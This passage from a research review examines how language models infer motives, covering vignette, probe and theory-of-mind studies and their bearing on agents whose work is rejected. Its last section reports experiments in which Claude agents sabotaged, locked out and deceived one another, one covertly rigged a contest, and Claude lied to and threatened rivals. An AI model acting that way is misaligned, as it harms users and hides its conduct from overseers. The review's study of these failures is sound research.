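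That is weaker agreement than it sounds, because a correlation over four averages is easily high. Llama-3.1-8B reached 0.92 even though it rated Bauer's character almost identically when he kept quiet (4.09) and when he went to the newspaper (4.08). Comparing silence with disclosure for each motive is more informative:

| Rating | Change among people when Bauer reports the fraud | Change in the five models |
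|---|---|---|
| Moral character | +1.23 | +0.62 to +2.61 |
| Duty | +2.55 | +0.62 to +4.95 |
| Concern for others | −0.01 | +0.65 to +3.52 |
| Self-interest | −0.80 | −3.07 to −0.31 |
| Intent to harm | +0.66 | −0.38 to +0.49 |

People thought better of Bauer for reporting the fraud, but they also suspected him more of wanting to hurt someone. The models showed little of this suspicion and also attributed to him a wish to help. Averaged over all versions, they rated intent to harm 1.07 points lower than people did and concern for others 1.13 points higher.

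The verdicts can still match because suspected malice was only weakly related to how people rated Bauer's character. With the other motives held constant, each extra point of perceived intent to harm went with a character rating 0.13 to 0.15 points lower. Taken at face value, this means that a model could rate malice a full point lower than people did and judge Bauer's character only about 0.15 points too favourably, which is hard to notice on a six-point scale. In four of the five models, the link between malice and character was even weaker. Both sets of ratings came from the same answer, so these figures don't show that anyone inferred a motive first and then judged Bauer by it.

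Testing how an agent judges an action therefore doesn't show what motive it attributes to the person who took it. Two agents could agree that a maintainer closed a request unfairly, while only one of them thinks the maintainer did it out of spite.

### Whether models hide malice or don't infer it

The low malice ratings could mean that a model infers very little malice, or that it infers some but has learned in training not to mention it. In the second case, an agent could still act on the malice it inferred.

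In *Large language models underrepresent malice and overreport virtue*, Wu and Shi (2026) tried to tell these explanations apart by comparing Gemma 4 12B's ratings with its internal activity. Gemma 4 12B is an open model from Google that researchers can inspect while it runs.

Wu and Shi first wrote a corpus of 70 everyday events, each in four versions that differ only in the sentence giving the motive, so the action alone doesn't reveal it. In one event, Tom tells his landlord that the upstairs tenant keeps a dog, which the lease forbids. The tenant has a larger flat, leaves the dog alone all day and recently argued with Tom about noise. In the four versions, Tom believes in following rules, worries about the dog, hopes to get the larger flat, or wants to get the tenant into trouble. For each spiteful text, they also wrote one version that denied the spite and another that denied a kind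 motive before asserting the spite. These additions make it harder for a classifier to succeed by spotting spiteful words. Volunteers who judged the 280 basic texts agreed with the intended motive 98% of the time.

On this corpus they trained four probes, one for each motive. A probe is a simple classifier trained on a model's internal activity to detect whether it carries certain information. They then ran the whistleblower story up to the point where Gemma was about to answer with a digit, and took two measurements there. One was the probe's score. The other was the model's expected rating, which weights each digit by the probability the model gave it:

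R = 1 × p(1) + 2 × p(2) + … + 6 × p(6).

To compare the two, they put both on a common scale, where 1 is the average for corpus texts that state the motive and 0 is the average for texts that state its opposite:

reading = (score − average for opposite) / (average for motive − average for opposite).

They treated duty as the opposite of intent to harm, and concern for others as the opposite of self-interest. The model's rating of a motive would be lower than the internal reading if the model were hiding that motive, and higher if it were exaggerating it.

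Wu and Shi preregistered the work by recording their hypotheses and analysis rules before the main test. In the first preregistration, they asked whether Gemma represented more intent to harm than it reported, and the data didn't support this. In the second, they extended the question to all four motives and counted a gap as real only if the 95% interval excluded zero both when Bauer told the compliance department and when he told the authorities. After a pilot, they ran the test on 200 new simulated respondents per version and got nearly identical numbers. This is weaker evidence than a replication with new people would be, because the model and story were the same and the invented respondents' details barely affected the answers.

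| Motive | Internal reading, compliance department | Rating, compliance department | Internal reading, authorities | Rating, authorities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duty | 0.69 | 1.18 | 0.66 | 1.26 |
| Concern for others | 0.05 | 0.79 | 0.08 | 0.75 |
| Self-interest | −0.11 | −0.15 | −0.15 | −0.17 |
| Intent to harm | 0.10 | −0.02 | 0.16 | 0.01 |

Gemma's ratings of duty and concern for others were much higher than the probe measurements. For self-interest and intent to harm, the gaps were small and their intervals included zero. Wu and Shi conclude that the model wasn't hiding malice, because the probes found little. When Bauer went to the newspaper, both measures of intent to harm rose to about half the level of the openly spiteful texts (0.53 in the probes and 0.46 in the ratings).

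A low reading means little unless the probe can detect malice. In a test of this, the internal reading rose to between 0.90 and 1.01 when the story stated outright that Bauer wanted to harm Schmitt. A sentence that only gave Bauer a reason to resent Schmitt raised the internal reading by 0.24 and the rating by 0.20.

The results for the two malevolent motives are less certain than those for the benevolent ones. The estimated gaps for intent to harm, −0.12 and −0.15, are at the very bottom of their intervals, which extend up to 0.06, so slight suppression remains possible. In one check on self-interest, adding a sentence saying that Bauer and Schmitt were rivals for a job raised the self-interest rating by 0.50 but the internal reading by only 0.03. The probe seems to have failed to detect a motive that affected the model's answer, so its low reading in the original story is weak evidence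 that the model inferred no self-interest.

Wu and Shi caution that a near-zero reading shows only that the model's activity has no signal along the one direction the probe measures. The model could represent malice in some other way. The readings also depend on which motive serves as the opposite, although the main results held with two other choices. Wu and Shi wrote the corpus with a language model's help, and they examined the internal activity of only one fairly small model.

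They also changed that activity by adding part of its average difference between the spiteful and the dutiful texts. When they added 88% of the difference, Gemma's ratings of intent to harm matched people's on average. This is evidence that the activity influences the answer, but the change affected ratings of other motives too. Ratings of self-interest moved close to the human level, and ratings of concern for others, which were already too high, rose further.

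Much newer models also give charitable ratings. When Bauer reported the fraud, Claude Haiku 5.5, Sonnet 5.5, Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.1 all rated Bauer's intent to harm lower than people did, by 0.08 to 1.71 points. It is unknown whether these ratings have the same internal causes as Gemma's.

These results don't show that the models are wrong about Bauer. He is fictional and has no real motive, so people may be too suspicious of him. He also does something admirable in three of the four versions, which is a good reason to judge him charitably. Gemma's ratings aren't always favorable, since it also rated him below the human average on duty and concern for others when he kept quiet about the fraud.

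### What a grudge changes

Rating scales introduce the idea of malice to respondents, so Wu and Shi used a parallel story to see which motives come up unprompted. In it, Stephan, an insurance employee, learns that colleagues have misled customers. In the original human experiment, 201 people explained his behaviour in their own words. Depending on what Stephan did, between 8.5% and 16.3% of them mentioned a wish to harm, embarrass or get back at the colleagues. For each version of the story, Gemma completed the sentence "Stephan acted this way because he wanted to" 100 times and mentioned such a motive at most once.

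Adding a sentence that gave Stephan a grudge against the colleagues raised the share to between 55% and 93%. Adding a sentence of similar length about moving an armchair left the share between 0% and 7%.

The size of that jump matters more for agents than the low starting point. Stephan could dislike his colleagues and still report them because they were misleading customers. No human participants saw the grudge version, so it isn't clear whether Gemma overreacted, but a little contrary context is clearly enough to change its charitable default. An agent's context might include an earlier quarrel with a maintainer, or a persona file that describes open-source projects as hostile to AI.

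The jump probably overstates how much the model's estimate changed. A hundred completions from one model are more like one person answering a hundred times than like a hundred people answering once. If the model usually gives the motive it estimates is most likely, a moderate change in its estimate can switch most of its answers at once. A similar sentence changed the ratings in the Bauer story much less. The free-text answers also shifted with the irrelevant armchair sentence, which raised mentions of duty from 35% to 72% when Stephan reported internally and cut them from 35% to 9% when he went to the regulator.

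### Harm, intention and blame

Models don't always judge intent charitably. Raimondi, Dalbagno and Gabbrielli (2025) tested them for the Knobe effect, a bias first described in people, in *Analysing Moral Bias in Finetuned LLMs through Mechanistic Interpretability*. When someone pursues a goal knowing that it will have a side effect they don't care about, people are more likely to say the side effect was intentional if it was harmful than if it was beneficial.

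Raimondi and colleagues used 80 such scenarios, half with harmful side effects and half with beneficial ones, and asked Llama, Mistral and Gemma models to rate intentionality from 0 to 10. They compared each model with its pretrained version, from before it was fine-tuned to follow instructions. The pretrained versions rated the two kinds of side effect much alike, while the fine-tuned versions rated the harmful ones as more intentional. This difference disappeared when the researchers replaced the activity of a single critical layer in the fine-tuned model with that of the pretrained version.

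This fits a rejected contribution better than the whistleblower story does. A maintainer who closes fifty inactive requests in an afternoon knows that some contributors will lose their work, but is only trying to clear a backlog. A model with this bias might call the loss intentional, which is a step toward calling it malicious. The models date from 2024 or earlier, and newer ones may behave differently.

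Yu, Kong and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning*, studied responsibility and blame on a larger scale, with 32 models and 7,639 questions. In one scenario, a general orders an artillery strike on either of two abandoned buildings, unaware that there are workers in one of them. A platoon leader who knows about the workers picks that building, and they are injured. Models had to judge how much blame to assign to the general, the platoon leader and a soldier who also knew about the workers. Their answers only partly matched those of two psychology experts, and larger models matched them more closely. Yu and colleagues discarded every question on which the experts disagreed, which will have removed many of the most ambiguous cases. The benchmark is therefore better for testing whether a model can use clear evidence about what someone knew than for testing what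 it assumes when that evidence is missing.

### Polite answers to provocation

Myers and Gao (2025), in *Uncovering Hidden Violent Tendencies in LLMs*, studied how models respond to provocation using the Violent Behavior Vignette Questionnaire, which describes ten everyday conflicts based on interviews with offenders and other community members in Canada. The questionnaire asks what respondents would do but doesn't measure why they think the other person caused the conflict.

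When models chose from a list running from ignoring the provocation to hitting the other person, they always chose the most passive options. Their written answers were also mostly polite and nonviolent. Myers and Gao then took prewritten pacifist, nonviolent and violent responses and calculated the probability each model assigned to each one as a continuation of the story. The violent response was the most likely in 13% of cases for Llama-3.1-8B, 31% for Mixtral-8x22B, 36% for a small Qwen model trained on DeepSeek's outputs, 51% for Mistral-7B and 77% for a larger version of the Qwen model. The study covers six models, but this calculation used Llama in place of GPT-4o-mini, which doesn't provide the necessary probabilities.

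Myers and Gao take this as a sign that models camouflage violent tendencies, which seems too strong because a text's probability also depends on its length and how ordinary its wording is. A model might also assign a high probability to a punch because it is a plausible next event in a story about a fight, even if the model isn't inclined to choose it. The probabilities do show that a polite answer reveals little about what else a model could easily produce. But the models never took an action, so we can't tell from these results what an agent would do.

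Each prompt also told the model to answer as a person of a given race and age from a given US county. Combining six racial and ethnic groups, six counties and three ages with the ten conflicts made 1,080 prompts per model. The personas affected even the written answers. There were 45 tests of whether race, location or age affected how closely those answers resembled the three types of response. Eighteen were significant at the 5% level, where chance alone would produce about two. Race and location had significant effects more often than age did.

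In the probability analysis, models generally gave violent responses a lower probability for 15-year-olds than for 25- or 35-year-olds, the opposite of what criminologists find. Location had no consistent effect. Violent responses were more probable for Denver personas in the Qwen models but less probable in Llama and Mixtral. The effects of race also differed between models, and Myers and Gao suggest that some models overcorrect for racial stereotypes. A line about who is speaking can therefore change a model's response to the same provocation in ways that would be hard to predict.

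### Credit, fault and luck

Before asking whether a maintainer was hostile, an agent might ask whether its request failed because of its own work or because of circumstances. Raj, Banerjee and colleagues (2025), in *Talent or Luck?*, studied how models make that choice about people. They built about 140,000 prompts in which a named person succeeds or fails at something, such as a programming class, and gave models four explanations to choose from. Effort and ability are causes within the person, while task difficulty and luck are circumstances. Their measure subtracts the probability of the second pair from that of the first:

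d = (p(effort) + p(ability)) − (p(difficulty) + p(luck)).

A model that assigns 50% to effort, 20% to ability, 20% to difficulty and 10% to luck scores 0.4, so it leans towards crediting or blaming the person.

The three models explained success and failure differently. Aya-Expanse-8B, the smallest, mostly attributed both to circumstances. Qwen-32B and Llama-3.3-70B cited effort most, although Qwen also often attributed failure to bad luck. When the prompt mentioned a second person with the same result, all three shifted towards blaming the person for failure. Adding an onlooker who offered an explanation also changed the answers, and the onlooker's identity affected the two larger models' answers more than Aya's.

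The explanations also varied with the named person's gender, race, religion and nationality. Raj and colleagues conclude that marginalized groups get less credit for success and more blame for failure, but their detailed results are more mixed. For example, the models often blamed French and German people for their own failures. These invented outcomes have no correct explanation, so the differences show that models treat people inconsistently but not which answers are wrong. *Debiasing Large Language Models toward Social Factors in Online Behavior Analytics* (2026) describes prompt aids that reduced such biases in three older open models.

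The study's four options don't include another person's ill will, so it can't detect hostile attribution directly. An answer that blames circumstances might refer to a hard task or an unlucky day, and an agent could likewise blame circumstances for a closed request without suspecting anyone.

### From onlooker to rejected party

In most of these studies, the model judges someone who has done nothing to it. In the clinic story, it plays a colleague of the two physicians. Schmitt has reason to feel wronged, but no one asked the models what motive Schmitt would attribute to Bauer. An agent whose account has just been reported is in Schmitt's position. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (2024) includes a test that casts the model as either the person who does something controversial or an observer, but never as the person it is done to.

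Having a language model answer the Ambiguous Intentions Hostility Questionnaire would fill this gap, because the unpleasant events in it happen to the reader. Searches found no study that did this, although one may exist in the clinical literature.

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Introvert*, came closest. They based a questionnaire on the social information processing model and gave it to 200 people and 200 simulated agents run by a language model. Its five stories are written in the second person. In one, a close friend leaves you out of a party, and in another, the leader of a group project dismisses your suggestions, much like a maintainer turning down a patch. Respondents rated on five-point scales how rejected, disrespected and angry they would feel, whether they would want revenge, and what they might do.

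The agents' answers were more moderate and more alike than people's. When asked whether they would need more information to explain what had happened, people used the whole scale, while the agents stayed near the middle. The agents' answers to different questions also correlated much more strongly than people's did. For example, the agents' willingness to threaten the other person and their willingness to hurt that person correlated at 0.86. Zhang and colleagues infer that once an agent decides on a motive, its later answers follow almost automatically. If so, a hostile reading would lead to retaliation more reliably in models than in Dodge's children, many of whom saw hostility and still didn't plan to retaliate. But the same correlations would appear if some simulated agents gave higher numbers to everything.

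The questionnaire has two weaknesses as a test of hostile attribution. It has no question about why the other person acted as they did, and some of its stories aren't very ambiguous. In one, a rival takes your seat, smirks and makes a sarcastic comment.

Training models to be polite could affect their answers in all of these studies, but there is little evidence on how. Wu and Shi planned to compare Gemma with its pretrained version, but that version's ratings barely distinguished spiteful texts from kind ones, so the comparison couldn't show whether Gemma's charitable readings come from fine-tuning or from its pretraining data. In the side-effect scenarios, fine-tuning made models harsher.

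There is some evidence that it matters whether the person describing a situation is the one affected by it. In *What Did They Mean?*, Yuan, Han and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-4o, Claude Opus and Gemini Flash about ambiguous coldness and silence, such as a supervisor who had been distant in two meetings. Half of the 24 questions came from the person affected, and the rest described somebody else's situation. Of the 72 answers, 29 settled on one explanation of what had happened. Some of these were charitable, as when Claude told a student who feared a teacher thought poorly of them that they were "probably reading too much into it".

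By a stricter standard, Yuan and colleagues found that only 9 answers left the interpretation open. That figure is probably too low. They counted advice against a model if it presupposed one interpretation, but one of their examples is a suggestion to have a gentle conversation to clear up the ambiguity, which doesn't presuppose one.

The models built on the teller's own suspicion or hope in 36% of first-person answers and 19% of third-person ones. In the questions about teachers and students, they did so in four of nine first-person answers and none of the nine third-person ones. The numbers are small, the models date from early 2025, and a single researcher coded the answers. Still, an agent that keeps notes always writes in the first person. If it records that a maintainer seemed hostile and rereads the note in its next session, it may build on its own suspicion in the same way.

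## What theory-of-mind tests show about reading intent

Theory of mind is the ability to infer what others know, believe, want or intend. Tests of this ability have correct answers, unlike vignettes that leave the motive open. Psychologists designed many of the tests for children and clinical patients, and researchers now give them to language models too.

In a false-belief task, Anna puts her keys in a drawer and leaves the room, and Ben moves them to a shelf. Anna will look in the drawer because she doesn't know Ben moved them. In a hinting task, a friend next to a closed window says "It's a bit hot in here", and the respondent has to work out that she wants it open. In an irony task, a father walks into a flour-covered kitchen and says "Wow, everything is so clean now!"

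In a faux pas task, someone causes offence without meaning to. Jill has just put up new curtains when her friend Lisa comes round, calls them horrible and hopes Jill will replace them. The respondent has to recognise both that the remark hurts Jill and that Lisa didn't know the curtains were new. Of the four tasks, this is the closest to a rejection that hurts someone unintentionally. A maintainer who closes a request may not know how much work went into it. The comparison isn't exact, because the maintainer closes the request on purpose, and the only doubts are about why they did it and whether they knew how it would affect the contributor.

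### GPT-4 and the curtains

*Testing theory of mind in large language models and humans* (Strachan, Albergo and colleagues, 2024) compared GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and LLaMA2-70B with people on all four kinds of task. Each model took each test in 15 separate sessions in 2023, and about 50 people took each test. Follow-up experiments brought the total number of human participants to 1,907. GPT-4 matched or beat people on everything except faux pas, where it scored clearly lower. GPT-3.5 failed almost every faux pas story, while LLaMA2-70B, otherwise the weakest model, outscored people on faux pas.

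GPT-4 correctly answered that Jill would be hurt. Its errors came when it was asked whether Lisa knew the curtains were new. It usually replied that the story didn't specify. Only two of 349 answers to questions of this kind stated that the speaker knew.

GPT-4 might have been unable to infer that Lisa didn't know, treated her ignorance as one possibility among several without ranking them, or considered it the most likely explanation but declined to commit. To test these explanations, Strachan and colleagues changed the question to whether it was more likely that Lisa knew or didn't know. GPT-4 then got every item right, which suggests that it had been reluctant to commit.

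But the correct answer was always that the speaker didn't know, so a model that assumed ignorance in everyone would also get full marks. To check for this, the team wrote six new stories, each in three versions where the remark suggested that the speaker didn't know, that they did, or neither. GPT-4's answers shifted with the evidence, as people's did. LLaMA2-70B gave similar answers to the neutral version and the one where the speaker seemed to know, so its high score on the original test probably came from assuming ignorance by default.

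The neutral stories most resemble a rejection that says only "Closing." GPT-4 said it couldn't tell in 42 of 90 answers to them (47%), compared with 28 of 303 (9%) for people. Strachan and colleagues see this kind of caution as excessive, but it is a good response when a maintainer closes an agent's request without explanation, because the agent avoids reading too much into it.

GPT-3.5 and LLaMA2-70B were too quick to see offence. When asked whether anyone in the neutral stories had said something they shouldn't have, GPT-3.5 answered yes 71% of the time and LLaMA2-70B always did, compared with 15% for GPT-4 and 19% for people. A model can therefore find offence where there is none and still assume that the speaker meant well.

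Holl-Etten, Schnaderbeck and colleagues (2026), in *Applied Theory of Mind and Large Language Models*, used a longer faux pas test that also asks why the speaker made the remark. In data from November 2023, GPT-4 came close to human accuracy, but across their three tests, up to 42% of its responses contained hedging words such as "maybe". They also report that scores vary between studies, with GPT-4 getting about 67% on a hinting task in one earlier study and close to 100% in Strachan's.

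### What newer models get right

Newer models have nearly mastered the classic tests. In *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks* (de Haan, van der Putten and van Duijn, 2026), GPT-5, Claude, DeepSeek R1 and Grok-3-mini made almost no errors on false beliefs, and none on stories about lies, jokes and misunderstandings. The flour-covered kitchen was one of the few stories that caused trouble. Claude and Grok-3-mini considered sarcasm but settled on a more charitable, incorrect reading, that the father had only looked at the clean part of the room.

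Altered versions of familiar stories still caused failures. In one, Adu puts a flower on a chest and leaves, and Lin then moves the flower to a suitcase. The models gave the textbook answer, that Adu would look on the chest, but a person picturing the room might expect Adu to see the flower on returning. De Haan's team conclude that reasoning before answering makes models more reliable at finding solutions but probably doesn't give them a new form of social understanding.

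*CogToM* (Tong, Yue and colleagues, 2026) tested 22 models, up to GPT-5.1, on 46 tasks. Most scores for emotions, desires and non-literal language fell between 80% and 95%. Questions of the kinds used in earlier benchmarks were mostly too easy to separate good models. On average, models scored considerably lower on a new task about harmful intentions than on the other intention tasks, although the averages include models from as early as 2023. GPT-5.1 scored 96% on recognising hidden emotions but only 62% on linking what people have seen to what they know. An agent needs that second skill to judge whether a maintainer has read its explanation.

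High scores also don't show how a model reaches its answers. Muchovej, Royka and colleagues (2026), in *GPT-4o Lacks Core Features of Theory of Mind*, object that benchmarks don't test for a causal model of other minds. *Language Models Solve a Classic Theory-of-Mind Task Using Domain-General Mechanisms* (2026) attributes success on one theory-of-mind task to general-purpose mechanisms for detecting divergence. For a rejected agent, this matters mainly if those mechanisms fail in unfamiliar situations, as they may have with the flower.

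### Indirect and unexplained disapproval

Searches found no benchmark of real workplace refusals with known motives. The closest work is *SCENE* (Jacniacki and Bilski, 2026), which tests six models in simulated group chats. The other members, also played by a language model, follow a norm that nobody mentions, such as responding to bad exam results with dark jokes. If the tested model breaks the norm, perhaps by offering earnest sympathy, the others show disapproval. *SCENE* measures how often the model then backs down within three turns by apologising, retracting its message or changing its tone.

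Claude Opus 4.7 backed down after 84.3% of these reactions and Gemini 3.1 Pro after 79.7%. Four open models ranged from 57.6% to 71.9%. Across models, the rate was 80.4% after direct criticism and 61.4% after mocking imitation, which suggests that models often miss disapproval when it is ironic. The measure can't show what motive a model inferred, because a model that thought the group was malicious might also apologise. Another limitation is that a language model did the scoring.

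Small open models show a similar weakness with irony. In *Pragmatic Theories Enhance Understanding of Implied Meanings in LLMs* (2025), three of them answered 78% to 80% of questions about indirect speech correctly, but only 40% to 55% of those about irony. Adding an explanation of how listeners work out implied meanings raised the best irony scores to between 55% and 73%.

A bare refusal poses a different problem because it has so few words to interpret. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026) reports that people often soften refusals with apologies, hedges and explanations, while models' own refusals were 90% explicit and never hedged. An agent that has learned the human convention might take a missing apology as contempt. That would be a mistake on GitHub, since most rejections in Nakashima's sample came without a reason.

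### From recognising a belief to using it

An agent has to work out what a maintainer knows, then use that to predict what the maintainer will do, judge what the maintainer did and choose its own response. *SimpleToM* (Gu, Tafjord and colleagues, 2024) tested prediction and judgement with 1,147 two-sentence stories, and later added newer models such as GPT-5. In one story, a can of Pringles has mouldy chips in it, and Mary picks it up in a supermarket and walks to the cashier. The models had to say whether Mary knows about the mould, whether she will pay or report it, and whether paying was reasonable. Each question had two possible answers, so guessing would score 50%.

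| Model | Awareness | Behaviour | Judgment |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 95.6% | 49.5% | 15.3% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 97.9% | 67.0% | 24.9% |
| GPT-5 | 98.5% | 64.4% | 40.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 97.3% | 73.8% | 65.8% |
| o1-preview | 95.6% | 84.1% | 59.5% |

In another story, Emily's neighbour sees her carrying a toolbox with a venomous snake hidden inside. GPT-4o predicted that the neighbour would call animal control. Its step-by-step reasoning slipped from the facts of the story to what the neighbour would do "upon knowing or suspecting" that the snake was there.

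The judgment scores raise the most concern about how agents respond to rejection. GPT-5 called reasonable behaviour unreasonable 60% of the time, although it almost always recognised that the person lacked the crucial fact. An agent that knows its patch fixes a serious bug could likewise call a maintainer unreasonable for rejecting it, even if the maintainer had no way of knowing that, and might then look for a bad motive. Some of these errors may occur because "reasonable" can be read as describing the outcome, and buying mouldy chips is a bad outcome whatever Mary knew.

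Saxena, Janzen and Maaß (2026), in *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs*, express the difference as a single number:

gap = accuracy on questions about mental states − accuracy on questions that require using them.

GPT-5 scored 98.5% on awareness and averaged 52.2% on behaviour and judgment, a gap of 46.3 percentage points. Saxena and colleagues tested three smaller open models and found gaps of 21.0 to 71.9 points on SimpleToM. On another benchmark the gaps ran from −0.8 to 8.5 points, and on a third, one model did better on the applied questions. The gap therefore depends on the task. It also depends on the testing procedure, since Llama-3.1-8B scored 99.4% on awareness and 28.9% on behaviour in Saxena's tests, but 88.1% and 38.5% in Gu's.

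Newer models do much better in games where they have to act on what others know. *Selective Deficits in LLM Mental Self-Modeling* (Ackerman, 2026) tested 28 models in a game where objects move between containers while characters enter and leave a room. At the end of a turn, one character has to name what is in a container, and a correct answer earns that character's team a point. Before that, the player can tell someone what is there, ask someone, or pass. Telling or asking loses half a point, and passing loses nothing. Telling the truth is worth the half point only if the listener is a teammate who has missed a change.

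When models had to act immediately, those older than GPT-5 did no better than chance, while the most recent matched ten human players on the tasks that involved other characters' minds. With time to reason first, the best models made almost no errors on any task. One task checks whether models treat opponents differently from teammates. The rules state who is on which side, so the task tests whether a model can act on a known conflict of interest, not whether it can tell a hostile party from a neutral one.

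### Would better inference still reduce errors?

High scores show that a model can work out a benign motive when asked for one, but not that an agent will consider one after a rejection in the middle of fixing a bug. Strachan and colleagues similarly suggested that GPT models could make such inferences but didn't make them spontaneously to reduce uncertainty.

The SimpleToM results offer rough and mixed evidence on whether models with better inference make fewer errors even without prompting. The ten of Gu's 21 models that scored above 95% on awareness averaged 65% on behaviour, compared with 33% for the other eleven. On judgment, however, they averaged 30%, compared with 34% for the rest. Strong and weak models also differ in many other ways, so even the difference in behaviour scores may not come from better inference about awareness.

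Gu and colleagues provide better evidence by keeping the model the same and changing the prompt. They added the model's own answer to the awareness question before asking the other two. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score rose from 67.0% to 96.9% on behaviour and from 24.9% to 84.1% on judgment. A general instruction to consider everyone's mental state raised the scores only to 68.9% and 27.1%. The model could already make the inference, but it did much better when the prompt included it. Even with its own answer in the prompt, GPT-4o reached only 42.2% on judgment.

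A simple calculation shows why prompting the inference can matter more than improving it. Let q be the share of rejections after which an agent stops to consider what the maintainer knew. Let c be its accuracy when it does so and b its accuracy when it doesn't. Then

overall accuracy = q × c + (1 − q) × b.

Suppose that c is 98%, b is 60% and q is 50%. These numbers are invented, though the first two are close to GPT-5's scores on awareness and behaviour. The agent would then be right 79% of the time. Perfect inference would raise that to 80%, while considering the question after 90% of rejections, instead of 60%, would raise it to 93%. Better inference would help a weak model with a low c much more.

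Models may also be getting better at considering other minds unprompted. *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models* (Sohail, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) had models play an employee who chooses whether to work or shirk, against a program that chooses whether to inspect. GPT-4.1 averaged 18.5 points per round, and 27.8 when it had to predict the program's move before choosing its own. GPT-5 averaged 26.6 without that step, about as much as people did.

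Better results in this game didn't always come from better inference. Gemini 2.0 Flash's average rose from 14.2 to 22.4 points when it had to make predictions, although it predicted less accurately than a coin toss. DeepSeek also scored higher while predicting no better than chance. Making predictions may have helped partly by changing how the models played, for example by making them switch between working and shirking more often.

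Both games also make it clear that the score depends on another player's knowledge or next move. A bug-fixing assignment gives no such cue, and the agent can keep working without asking why a maintainer closed its request. *NormAct* (2026), a benchmark for agents in physical settings, offers a way to separate failures to recognise an unspoken norm from failures in which the agent recognises the norm but doesn't act on it or puts the task first. In a check of 120 cases from GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3 Pro, failures to act on a recognised norm were harder to label consistently than failures to recognise one.

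Even an agent that reads a motive correctly can respond badly. *Beyond Right and Wrong* (2026) found that models judging other people's norm violations favoured intervening, whereas people more often do nothing. In a direct test, researchers would reject an agent's work mid-task, leave evidence of an ordinary reason for the rejection somewhere in the project, and see whether the agent looks for it before responding.

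## How agents react to interference, failure and outsiders in experiments

Researchers have used vignettes and theory-of-mind tests to study how models interpret what somebody meant. They have also put agents in situations where something goes wrong and watched what the agents did. The experiment most like a mid-task rejection is in Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), a set of studies of the company's own Claude models.

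### Three agents and one program

Each episode had three copies of the same Claude model, each on its own virtual machine (a computer simulated in software). All three could change a fourth machine, which held a program written in Python. Each agent had to migrate that program to a different language (Rust, Go or TypeScript), and none knew at first that the others existed. Anthropic ran 120 episodes per model and watched each episode for four hours.

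An agent in this position might install its Rust version and soon find a Go version in its place. According to Anthropic, all the models "quickly assumed that others were purposefully impeding their work" and began to sabotage one another and protect their own work. They locked one another out of the shared machine, shut down one another's programs and disguised what they were doing. The attacks grew more aggressive over time.

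An episode could end with a victory by force (usually a lockout), with all but one agent giving up, with a truce, or without a settlement. Mythos 5, one of the most capable models in the study, reached a truce in 98% of its episodes. Most episodes with the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or without a settlement.

In some of the episodes that Anthropic counted as truces, an agent first won by force, then undid the lockout and made peace. So the 98% doesn't mean that Mythos 5 read the others charitably from the start. The reasoning of Mythos Preview, an earlier model, shows how an agent could justify a lockout. It described cutting off the others' access as "Very aggressive, potentially harmful to real colleagues", then raised the possibility that an endless conflict that made the system unusable would be worse.

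Agents stopped fighting when they recognised that the others had conflicting instructions and were not hostile. Many then apologised in writing, removed their harmful code and asked for a human to step in. One Opus 4.8 agent wrote "My peers have behaved with integrity" and admitted that it had behaved badly. This suggests that a charitable reading calms conflict, but Anthropic doesn't report comparing agents that learned about the conflicting instructions with agents that didn't. Some agents may have stopped for another reason and looked for an explanation afterwards.

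Truces between agents could also be bad for the users. In several episodes, Mythos 5 agents agreed to keep whichever version ran fastest. The Rust agent proposed this contest expecting Rust to win, and in its reasoning it reminded itself not to be seen choosing measures that favoured Rust. The other two agents gave up their migrations gracefully. *The Agents Called a Truce. Why Did the Users Still Lose?* (2026) points out that two of the three users then didn't get what they had asked for. A good response to interference therefore includes telling the user about it, as the agents that asked for a human did.

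### A spoiled puzzle that fights back

The experiment resembles the one in which Dodge's boys heard their puzzle crash. Each agent lost work it had been told to do, but the other agents were only installing their own versions and, at least at first, meant no harm. An agent that inferred sabotage from the first overwritten file was reading too much into it.

That stops being true once someone retaliates. Dodge's unseen boy was a recording and couldn't react, but when a Claude agent locked out a colleague, it gave that colleague good evidence of a hostile opponent. By the second hour, an agent that believed others were deliberately obstructing it was probably right. Because assuming hostility can provoke it, only the agents' first few inferences are a fair test of bias.

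The feedback also means that constant conflict between groups is compatible with a fairly weak bias in each agent. Suppose an agent has a probability h of retaliating each time it finds its work overwritten, and that each of three agents has this experience n times. If the decisions are independent, the chance that at least one agent starts a fight is

P(fight) = 1 − (1 − h)³ⁿ.

If h is 5% and n is 10 (both invented), the formula gives 79%, even though each agent would let 95% of the incidents pass. Copies of one model tend to make similar decisions, so the true figure would be lower. The calculation still shows why counting episodes with a fight is a poor way to measure how readily one agent infers hostility.

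The Claude study had no equivalent of Dodge's friendly and hostile versions. Researchers could add them by leaving a note beside the overwritten program. In one condition, the note would say that the user had asked for Go, and in another, that the author wanted to stop the Rust migration.

Hostile attribution may not explain all of the attacks. The reasoning Anthropic quotes is mostly about how to win, and the Mythos Preview agent considered a lockout while calling the other agents colleagues. Anderson's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* (August 2026) connects the conflict to overeager pursuit of assigned goals, which more aggressive reinforcement learning could make worse. On this account, the agents attacked because the others were in the way, which would make the attacks proactive aggression.

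Anderson also describes a simulated business competition in which Claude lied and threatened rivals. Anthropic attributed this to training in business and in resisting adversarial agents, and the behaviour disappeared when Anthropic left that training out of Opus 4.8. This fits Anderson's account, but training a model to resist adversaries could also teach it to assume other agents are hostile. Anthropic doesn't report how many agents stated a hostile motive before their first attack, a figure that would help distinguish the two explanations.

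Claude models can also be too trusting. In another of Anthropic's experiments, an agent chose between options such as two routes, using reports from four scouts. One scout lied at a set rate, and nobody warned the agent that a scout might lie. The scouts' reports overlapped, so the lies eventually contradicted honest reports. When the scout lied more often, Mythos 5 still chose correctly about 85% of the time, while the accuracy of the Sonnet models fell to 62%. Anthropic concludes that making agents generally more or less suspicious would fix one kind of error and worsen the other.

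### Who gets the blame for a failure

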